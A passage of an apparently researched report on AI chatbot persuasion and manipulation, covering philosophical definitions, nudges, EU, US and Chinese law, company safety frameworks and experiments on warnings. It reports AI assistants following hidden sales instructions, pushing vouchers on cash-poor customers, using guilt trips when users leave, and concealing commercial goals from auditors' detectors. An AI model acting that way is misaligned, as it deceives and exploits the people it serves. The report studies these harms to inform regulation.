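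Small effects could also add up. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* calls the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every week a "captive audience". The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment may have changed the positions of 1% of its users. At that rate, a chatbot used by 10 million voters would change the positions of 100,000. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so many of the changes would cancel out. To avoid this, a company would have to push everyone the same way, and it would risk discovery each time. The 100,000 figure is also as uncertain as the 1% it is based on, and the true effect may be zero.

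### What outsiders can't measure

Independent researchers can build their own chatbots, test commercial ones with simulated users, and ask people to donate their conversations. None of these methods shows how often the public asks chatbots for advice on a purchase or a vote, or which users use them for hours every day. People who donate their conversations may differ from other users.

It is also hard to tell from conversations what a company has instructed its chatbot to do. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at telling whether a sales push came from a hidden company goal or from the model itself. When the assistant had instructions to conceal the goal, the software scored 53% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training it on several styles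 of instruction raised the score to 84%, but an auditor won't know which styles a company uses.

The largest gap in the research is what people do after the conversation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues could remove political advertisements from real Facebook feeds in 2020 because Meta worked with them. In a similar trial of a sales chatbot, researchers could switch off its commercial goal for a random group of customers, then compare what both groups bought, returned and cancelled over the following months. Companies can run this kind of test whenever they like, as StubHub did with its fees, and they don't have to publish the results.

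## When influence becomes manipulation: the ethical debate

Researchers could measure how much a sales chatbot's commercial goal changes what people buy by switching the goal off for a random group of customers. They would still have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The main accounts variously define it as influence that bypasses reason, stays hidden, tricks people or pressures them.

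Three cases show how these definitions differ. In the first, an employer enrols new staff in a pension at 3% of pay and sends them a letter explaining how to opt out. In the second, a shop's website shows a sale countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads. In the third, a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot about headache tablets. The chatbot truthfully describes an $8 brand's childproof bottle and long history, but leaves out that a $3 brand contains the same dose of the same ingredient.

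| Manipulation as | Pension default | False countdown | One-sided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only for staff who never think about it | No, because shoppers reason from the deadline | No |
| Hidden influence | No, because the letter explains it | Yes, until the shopper sees it restart | Only if the customer doesn't know it is promoting the brand |
| Trickery | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to mislead |
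| Pressure | Barely | Yes, but so is a real deadline | No |

### Bypassing reason

Subliminal advertising, as James Vicary described it, would bypass reason completely, because a message that people can't see gives them nothing to think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few ordinary tactics work like this. Someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has often thought a good deal about the decision.

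A looser definition, which counts any influence that doesn't appeal to reason as manipulation, is too broad. Dressing smartly for a job interview is weak evidence of how an applicant will work, yet few people would call it manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often take a credible person's word without consciously weighing it, and that this isn't manipulation either.

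The false countdown is a problem for both versions, because a shopper who hurries to buy, believing the price will rise in ten minutes, has reasoned well from a false belief. The pension default raises a different difficulty. One employee never opens the letter and joins the scheme without any reasoning, while a colleague reads it and decides that 3% sounds sensible. The employer has treated them identically but has manipulated only the first.

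The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. In his view, they intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This covers the countdown, which uses a shopper's good sense about deadlines against them. It also covers the chatbot if the pharmacy meant to stop customers noticing that the cheaper tablets would do. An employer who would be just as pleased to see staff save after careful thought is not trying to interfere with their thinking, even if many stay in the scheme out of inertia.

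### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often use a similar definition, in which the person lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence. People who discover they have been manipulated commonly complain that they feel like someone else's puppet, which fits these definitions.

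It is less clear what has to be hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that governments put graphic warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings.

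By this standard, the pension default is open, since most employees can guess that their employer wants them to save. Whether the chatbot is open depends on what the customer knows about it. Labeling it as working for the brand reveals its aim, but the customer still can't see what it has left out.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can work even when its target is aware of it. He imagines a marketing expert who has no plans for children and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why they appear, but they still make her doubt her decision. Susser and colleagues would deny that this is manipulation. In their view, people who recognise an influence and give in to it have acted on a bad reason, or been coerced if they couldn't resist, but nobody has secretly taken over their decision.

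Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. If manipulation has to be hidden, a shopper who reloads the page and sees the countdown restart has not been manipulated, although the shop did the same thing to everyone. Whether a shopper was manipulated then depends partly on luck. The definition also suggests that shoppers should protect themselves by being more alert, when the better remedy is to stop the shop from using false countdowns. Susser and colleagues have a partial reply, because they also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. On this definition, a false countdown is a manipulative practice even when a shopper realizes it is false.

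### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. The countdown does this by creating a false belief and a needless sense of urgency. The chatbot does it without making false statements, by drawing the customer's attention to the bottle instead of the ingredient.

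This is the best of the four accounts of the chatbot, but its supporters disagree about whose standards count. Noggle originally argued that the manipulator's own standards count. On that view, a sales assistant who sincerely believes that the brand is better could describe only its advantages without manipulating anyone, and a chatbot may have no beliefs to apply the test to. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which risks classifying a sincere but mistaken adviser as a manipulator.

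Nagging and emotional blackmail usually involve no trick, so some philosophers describe this kind of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because refusing would upset the doctor. Pressure alone doesn't explain well why a false sale countdown is manipulative, since a sale that really ends tonight puts shoppers under the same pressure. Most supporters of this account claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

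Noggle has since tried to cover both trickery and pressure in one theory, which he restates in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). He argues that manipulators lead people into mistakes. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement.

This helps us judge defaults. Suppose an employer picks a poor pension fund because the fund pays it a commission. Some staff know this and intend to switch, but keep putting it off. They have no false beliefs and feel no pressure, but the employer is profiting from a mistake it can predict. A default that suits most staff doesn't depend on a mistake in the same way. It is more doubtful that all manipulative pressure works through mistakes. A parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have sensibly decided that some peace is worth the cost of the phone.

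Another response is to count an influence as manipulation if it meets any one of several definitions. Klenk objects that this approach inherits the mistakes of each definition and obscures how different tactics need different remedies. For instance, disclosure may deal with a hidden aim but does nothing about pressure. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation has no strict definition, only more and less typical cases. Anne Barnhill suggests it often matters more to identify which feature of an influence people are complaining about, and then ask whether that feature is objectionable.

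Barnhill's advice works well for the three cases. The complaints that the countdown is false and that the chatbot withholds the most useful fact don't depend on a cognitive bias. A pension default may rely on inertia without manipulating employees, even though few of them would call inertia a reason for saving. Evidence that an influence exploited a bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it was manipulative.

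### The dispute over nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008). They began with a school cafeteria, where the manager has to put some food at the front of the line. She could choose it at random, to make the most money or to improve the children's health. An employer likewise has to decide what happens to staff who don't return a pension form. They added that nudges leave people free to choose something else with little effort. They also adopted a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

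The argument from unavoidability doesn't justify every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded subway who can't help bumping into other passengers. This doesn't entitle him to bump a rival off the train so that the rival misses a job interview. Similarly, an employer has to set some default, but can choose it for a bad reason. Thaler and Sunstein's defence therefore depends more on easy exit and publicity.

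Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) argued that being able to opt out easily protects people's options but not their control over their own thinking. An official who uses people's inertia to get a result has, to some extent, replaced their judgement with his or her own. Hausman and Welch thought this could be more insidious than an open restriction, because people can see a ban and argue against it. They did not object to giving people information, and accepted that some other nudges are justified.

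A default replaces more judgement for some people than for others. Most employees soon left the 12% pension default, but the lower-paid staff who tended to stay may not have decided that they could afford it. Hausman and Welch's objection is strongest for people like them, and weakest where a default matches what most people say they want when they have to choose.

Luc Bovens (2009) worried about transparency because he thought that nudges typically work best when people are unaware of them. He wanted a watchful person to be able to detect each nudge, and considered it insufficient for a government to announce that it uses defaults and framing without saying where. Later evidence makes his requirement easier to meet, since nudges seem to work about equally well when people know about them.

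Bovens also feared that people would lose the habit of looking after themselves if others always arranged their choices. A child who eats salad only because it is at the front of the line may eat cake everywhere else. Short trials can't test this fear. The pension data are weak evidence against it, since many automatically enrolled workers later changed their contributions themselves.

### Building competence, and Bernays's defence

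Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) argued for boosts, which teach people to make better decisions, as an alternative to nudges. A nudge such as an employer's default should stop affecting new staff once it is withdrawn, whereas a skill should remain after the teaching stops. Boosts are also hard to use secretly, because people have to cooperate to learn a skill.

One boost teaches people to turn percentages into whole numbers. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy women. Only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer, although many people think that a woman who tests positive almost certainly has it. People who learn this method can also use it to check misleading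 advertisements.

Teaching takes time, and its effects can be small. Daniel Fernandes and colleagues (2014) combined 201 studies of financial literacy and found that training explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behaviour. Tim Kaiser and colleagues (2022) later analysed 76 randomised trials and found larger effects, but a default enrols far more people with much less effort. Teaching is a better answer to the one-sided chatbot, because a customer who has learned to compare active ingredients can do so in any shop. Shoppers could also learn to test countdowns by reloading the page, but it would be unfair to make them responsible for catching a shop's lies.

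Edward Bernays's democratic defence of persuasion, that someone has to narrow people's choices for them, resembles Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria argument. But he relied on open competition among persuaders as a safeguard, while they rely on easy opt-outs and publicity. Competition protects people when they can hear from several sides and know who is speaking. It fails when a sponsor hides, because rivals can't answer an advertisement that nobody recognises as one. The "Torches of Freedom" march would also have failed the publicity principle, since American Tobacco could hardly have disclosed its role without spoiling the protest.

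Bernays insisted that persuasion should never replace education, a principle close to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's position. But his own methods did little to improve people's competence. For example, someone who considers buying a piano because fashionable people have music rooms doesn't get better at deciding what to buy next.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator means to influence someone. A chatbot that learns from approval ratings may give a customer a misleading answer even though nobody wanted it to. If manipulation requires an intention to trick, the chatbot hasn't manipulated the customer, even if a dishonest pharmacist who gave the same answer would have.

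In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask four questions about a system's influence: whether training rewards it, whether the system intends it, whether it is covert and whether it does harm. They define a system as intending an effect if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to achieve some objective, so intent doesn't require a conscious mind.

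One way to look for such intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If the pharmacy's chatbot began praising the own-label tablets as soon as they became more profitable, its earlier silence about them would seem less accidental. The airline assistants that switched from recommending a refund to pushing a voucher adapted in roughly this way, although they were following instructions to do so.

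However, Carroll and colleagues report no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. Ignoring intent is also a problem, because a system trying out replies at random during training might mislead someone once, and it seems odd to call that manipulation.

Klenk's account of manipulation does not require intent. It classes an influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method was not chosen to help the person see reasons for acting that way. The aim can be a function, and Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that a website's design can serve a function that nobody intended. For example, software can test several page designs and automatically keep the one that sells the most. If that design contains a false countdown, the page is manipulative on Klenk's account even if no one at the company has looked at it.

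By the same reasoning, a system can manipulate people with true facts if it selects those facts only because they sell. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would produce if its purpose were to reveal reasons. A chatbot built to inform customers would surely mention that the two tablets have the same ingredient, so omitting this is evidence of manipulation.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Under it, an employer that introduces automatic enrolment because it works, rather than because it helps staff understand pensions, is manipulating them. Klenk accepts this result for well-meaning choice architects and for parents of young children, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. He also concedes that all generative AI may be manipulative on his account, which would make the word useless for distinguishing good chatbots from bad ones.

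Looking at the people responsible may be more practical. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designers, the user or the product's purpose, or relying on foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. A company that rewards a chatbot for sales can foresee that it may learn to mislead customers, so the company can be at fault whether or not the chatbot itself counts as a manipulator.

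### Is the wrong in the process or in the harm?

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the undermining of someone's reasoning, and it occurs even if the attempt to manipulate them fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A shopper who spots a false countdown timer and closes the page has suffered only process harm.

Measuring outcome harm requires a comparison, so it can be harder than it sounds. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. That comparison is simple for a customer who pays $5 extra for the same tablet, but much harder for someone whose political views change after months of using a recommendation feed. Their views might have changed anyway, and researchers would have to choose whether to compare the feed with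 a random one, a competitor's or none at all. People with different politics will also disagree about which changes are harmful.

Harm can't be the only objection to manipulation, because some manipulation helps people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many people would approve of what the friend did and still wish he had found an honest way to do it.

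Susser and colleagues explain this remaining objection by arguing that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, which they consider a deeper harm than losing money. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds a practical reason to respect people's own decisions: outsiders usually know less about a person's life than the person does, so even a kind manipulator is likely to make mistakes. Thomas Douglas proposes a right against mental interference, which could cover subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026).

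Other philosophers doubt that the process is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that people reasonably accept a good deal of manipulation, for example in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, the false countdown is wrong if shoppers have a right not to be lied to. The one-sided chatbot is a harder case, because it isn't obvious that customers have a right to hear about a cheaper product from the company selling the more expensive one.

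The two kinds of harm also require different evidence. A developer can look for process harm in a chatbot's replies before releasing it, but has to study people to find outcome harm. Manipulative tactics were a poor predictor of influence in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, so a chatbot could do well on a test of its tactics and still talk customers into buying the $8 tablets.

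## Laws, company rules and tested safeguards

An AI system breaks the European Union's ban on manipulative AI only if it uses an improper technique and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Consumer law has a much lower threshold for a violation. The newest laws, which cover companion chatbots, mostly require notices and safety plans, and researchers have tested few of these measures on people.

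### The AI Act's ban, element by element

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025, and a large company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the bans, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they aren't binding.

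Article 5(1)(a) contains the manipulation ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines divide the ban into conditions, and that it applies only to systems that meet all of them.

**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which barely work. The European Parliament pushed for the other two, according to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques include those that exploit cognitive biases. FPF explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". A chatbot that learned manipulative tactics from training data or users' ratings could therefore fall under the ban. The guidelines are more lenient if the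 manipulation is incidental and the developer took proper steps to prevent it.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This distortion can be the system's aim or its effect. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, such as open argument.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether it can be undone.

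Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. It doesn't list loneliness, which may make some users of companion apps easy to influence.

If the pharmacy secretly told its one-sided chatbot to sell the $8 brand instead of the identical $3 tablets, a regulator could call this deceptive. The pharmacy would reply that shop assistants have always praised the more expensive product.

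Distortion would be easier to prove. The regulator could switch off the sales instruction for a random half of customers and compare what the two halves bought. The book-shopping experiment suggests the difference could be large.

The case would probably fail on harm, because each customer loses only $5. A million such sales would cost customers $5 million in total, but it is doubtful that trivial losses to many people add up to significant harm. The ban fits better if the chatbot talks someone out of medicine they need. Article 5(1)(b) might also cover the airline assistants that used a customer's lack of money to push a voucher worth $270 less than the refund, since that loss is serious for someone who has almost nothing.

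The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban can cover a system whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the developer hasn't added adequate safeguards. The manipulation ban has no such wording, though such wording would suit chatbots that companies reward for sales.

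### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 poses a greater legal risk to the pharmacy. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision, even if they cause no significant harm. Leaving out an important fact can be enough to violate it.

British law is similar. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of an agent that doesn't disclose that a seller has paid it to promote a product. This is a misleading practice if it leads the average consumer to a different decision. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, has also issued guidance on AI agents. Its main point, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is that a business is responsible for its AI agents just as it is for its human ones.

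Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act also regulates deceptive design, but it covers less than its wording suggests. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it applies only to online platforms and excludes anything that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that this leaves it unclear which cases remain. A pharmacy selling its own stock isn't a platform, so the rule doesn't cover its chatbot.

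On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to close this gap. Its Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive and ban all traders from using manipulative interfaces. The Commission could fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš counts ten deceptive designs among the practices that the act would always prohibit. They include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, as Amazon's link for declining Prime did.

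The proposal also covers AI agents that make purchases. When customers first use one, they would have to choose whether it needs their approval for every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, thinks a further duty to inform customers should stop these agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to work for the buyer while serving a seller.

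In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch praises a rule that would require companies to remind customers when a free trial is about to end, and to charge them only if they then agreed to continue. But the rule covers only trials that are completely free, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro.

The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal doesn't contain one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It bans advertising based on profiles only where the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor, or where the profile uses sensitive data such as health records. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's proposed power to add new deceptive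 designs to the blacklist, but say it remains to be seen how well the law would protect people who use AI agents.

None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text. Its rules would apply a year after it enters into force. According to Busch and colleagues' page, the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

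The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, they must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition wouldn't cover a chatbot that sells painkillers, though it might cover one that could shift an election.

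OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026 but is still working out the procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft in which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, with a maximum of ten years.

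Manipulation hasn't been the European Commission's priority so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and models that are becoming harder to monitor. An advisory forum discussed AI companions that month, only as a possible subject for future work.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal ban on manipulative AI. The FTC relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the $5 painkiller case might have a better chance under this law than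 under the AI Act.

The subscription law that the FTC used against Amazon remains in force. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a broader FTC rule that would have made cancelling as easy as joining, ruling that the agency had skipped a required step in making it. That September the FTC began a study of companion chatbots by ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test the chatbots and make money from them. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

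States have gone further on companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous conversation that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, and requires reminders every three hours to take a break when the operator knows that the user is a minor. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue. An earlier draft of the California law would have banned companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that ban.

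Washington State's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with manipulation most directly. It bars chatbots from pretending to feel lonely, abandoned or hurt when a minor tries to end a conversation. Companion apps used these same tactics in the audit of farewells.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave as soon as they asked. It also would have banned using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, which could cover purchases as well as time spent chatting.

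### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities require extra protection, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. King describes the threshold as exploratory. A model would reach it if someone could misuse the model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company plans to extend its tests to audio, video and models that act on their own.

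OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, in 2023, had tracked it as one of four categories of risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, just above the threshold from low. The revised framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and said it would deal with others through its usage policies and by investigating influence campaigns.

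The field evidence gives this argument some support, since no one has yet shown that AI persuasion causes damage on that scale. But a company that stops measuring a risk may be slow to notice when it grows. Three months later, OpenAI signed the EU's code, which committed it to assessing harmful manipulation anyway.

Neither framework would stop a chatbot from steering someone towards a sponsored book. That depends on the rules for everyday behaviour. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. That rule concerns the model's own agenda, which is different from a shop's.

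Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also offers a test much like the publicity principle that Thaler and Sunstein adopted: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude can limit what it does, but they may not use it to manipulate customers against their own interests, for example with false urgency.

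These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Nearly all the models in the audit of customer assistants followed a hidden sales goal, so outsiders have good reason to test how the models actually behave.

### A warning before the conversation

Laws often assume that people can protect themselves once they know what a chatbot might be doing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this assumption in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an LLM set up to change their political views, some participants read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

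In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. A third group in that experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for.

| Experiment | Warning | Effect on the shift in opinion (points out of 100) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
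| Fifteen questions | General | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.04 |
| Fifteen questions | General, plus the AI's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Combining the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 59%. This may be too high, because their combined estimate in points is a reduction of 2.1, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. However, the two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). There is strong evidence that warnings reduce persuasion, but it is less certain that they halve it.

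Telling people which side the AI would take made no noticeable difference. They could probably work it out, because the AI argued against nearly everyone's starting opinion.

The result also helps to explain why the AI persuaded people. The warning gave them no facts about housing, only a reason to doubt the source, and the AI's influence shrank. Some of that influence therefore depended on people assuming the AI was even-handed, which is more a matter of trust than of cognitive bias. The warning didn't reliably lower people's trust in AI in general.

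It is less clear why this warning worked when "Sponsored" labels and warnings about sycophancy made little difference. This warning explained how an AI might mislead, which a one-word label doesn't do, and warnings may also affect political opinions differently from purchases. Participants read it only once, just before the conversation, but people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

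Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether people became better judges of arguments or simply harder to persuade. A warning could do harm if it made people resist good medical advice as firmly as they would a sales pitch.

### Forewarning, inoculation and pauses

Psychologists studied warnings about persuasion long before chatbots. Jonathan Freedman and David Sears (1965) told high-school students that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Students told ten minutes ahead were less persuaded than those told just before the talk. Petty and Cacioppo (1977) found that people use the time to think of counterarguments. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn (2003) reviewed the research and confirmed that warnings generally increase resistance. They also found that people sometimes shift towards the expected message before they hear it, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

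Inoculation goes further by giving people a weak version of an argument and showing them how to answer it. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) tested it on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged 12.6 among people who read no attack on the belief and 6.6 among those who read one without preparation. It averaged 10.3 among people who, before the attack, had read some arguments against the belief along with answers to them. Reading only supporting arguments beforehand helped much less (7.4).

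Modern versions of inoculation teach people to recognise manipulative tactics, which is more practical than preparing them for every argument. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about tactics such as emotional language as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who answered a test question within about a day recognised the tactic about 5 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video. However, people who recognise a tactic may still be swayed by it. Critics have also argued that inoculation games make people suspicious of true and false news alike, but a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

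Training people to spot emotional language would do little against an AI that persuades with a long list of facts. The warning about one-sided information fits that tactic better.

Some evidence supports pauses, though most of it comes from outside conversations with AI. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 users of an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening a distracting app such as Instagram, then offers them the chance to back out. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the distracting apps. In a further experiment, the chance to back out had more effect than the wait. These users had chosen to install the app, so people who never asked for a pause might just find it annoying.

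A longer pause doesn't necessarily help. American law gives people three days to cancel some purchases from door-to-door sellers, but Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that had to offer such periods and found that customers rarely used them. Some were presumably happy with their purchases. Others may have put off cancelling out of inertia, which the remedy required them to overcome.

### Which legal remedies have evidence behind them

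| Remedy | Where the law uses or proposes it | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Full price from the start | FTC rule on event tickets and short stays, since May 2025 | Strong: StubHub's late fees raised spending |
| A plain way to refuse | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Strong: far fewer people accepted the data plan when the buttons were plain |
| Active consent after a free trial | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Good but indirect: many subscribers leave when a new bank card forces them to choose |
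| Disclosure of paid promotion | EU and UK consumer law | Weak for short labels, better for a warning that explains the risk |
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | New York and California | Little, since people stay to be polite to companions they know are software |
| Reminder to take a break | California and the Chinese draft | Indirect: short pauses helped people who had asked for them |
| No guilt trips when a user leaves | Washington State, from 2027 | Mixed: they prolong chats, but by less than arousing curiosity does |

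The remedies with the strongest evidence change the page or the default, so they work even for customers who pay no attention. The evidence is weaker for remedies that depend on a notice, although these cost companies less and are easier for legislators to pass.

A law can fail to cover the most effective tactic. Under Washington's ban on feigned distress, a company could drop the pleading replies, keep the more effective "one more thing" tactic and perhaps still comply.

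Some bans don't need evidence that the tactic works. False urgency did not increase sign-ups in the data plan experiment, but a shop still has no good reason to claim falsely that a product is almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposed act would make such claims illegal.

Experimental evidence also supports requiring AI systems to argue truthfully, since instructing an AI to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This requirement would help less with the pharmacy's chatbot, which can sell the $8 tablets without saying anything false. A regulator could require that chatbot to show the active ingredient and the price of the cheapest equivalent beside every recommendation, and could run a randomised trial to check whether customers then chose differently.
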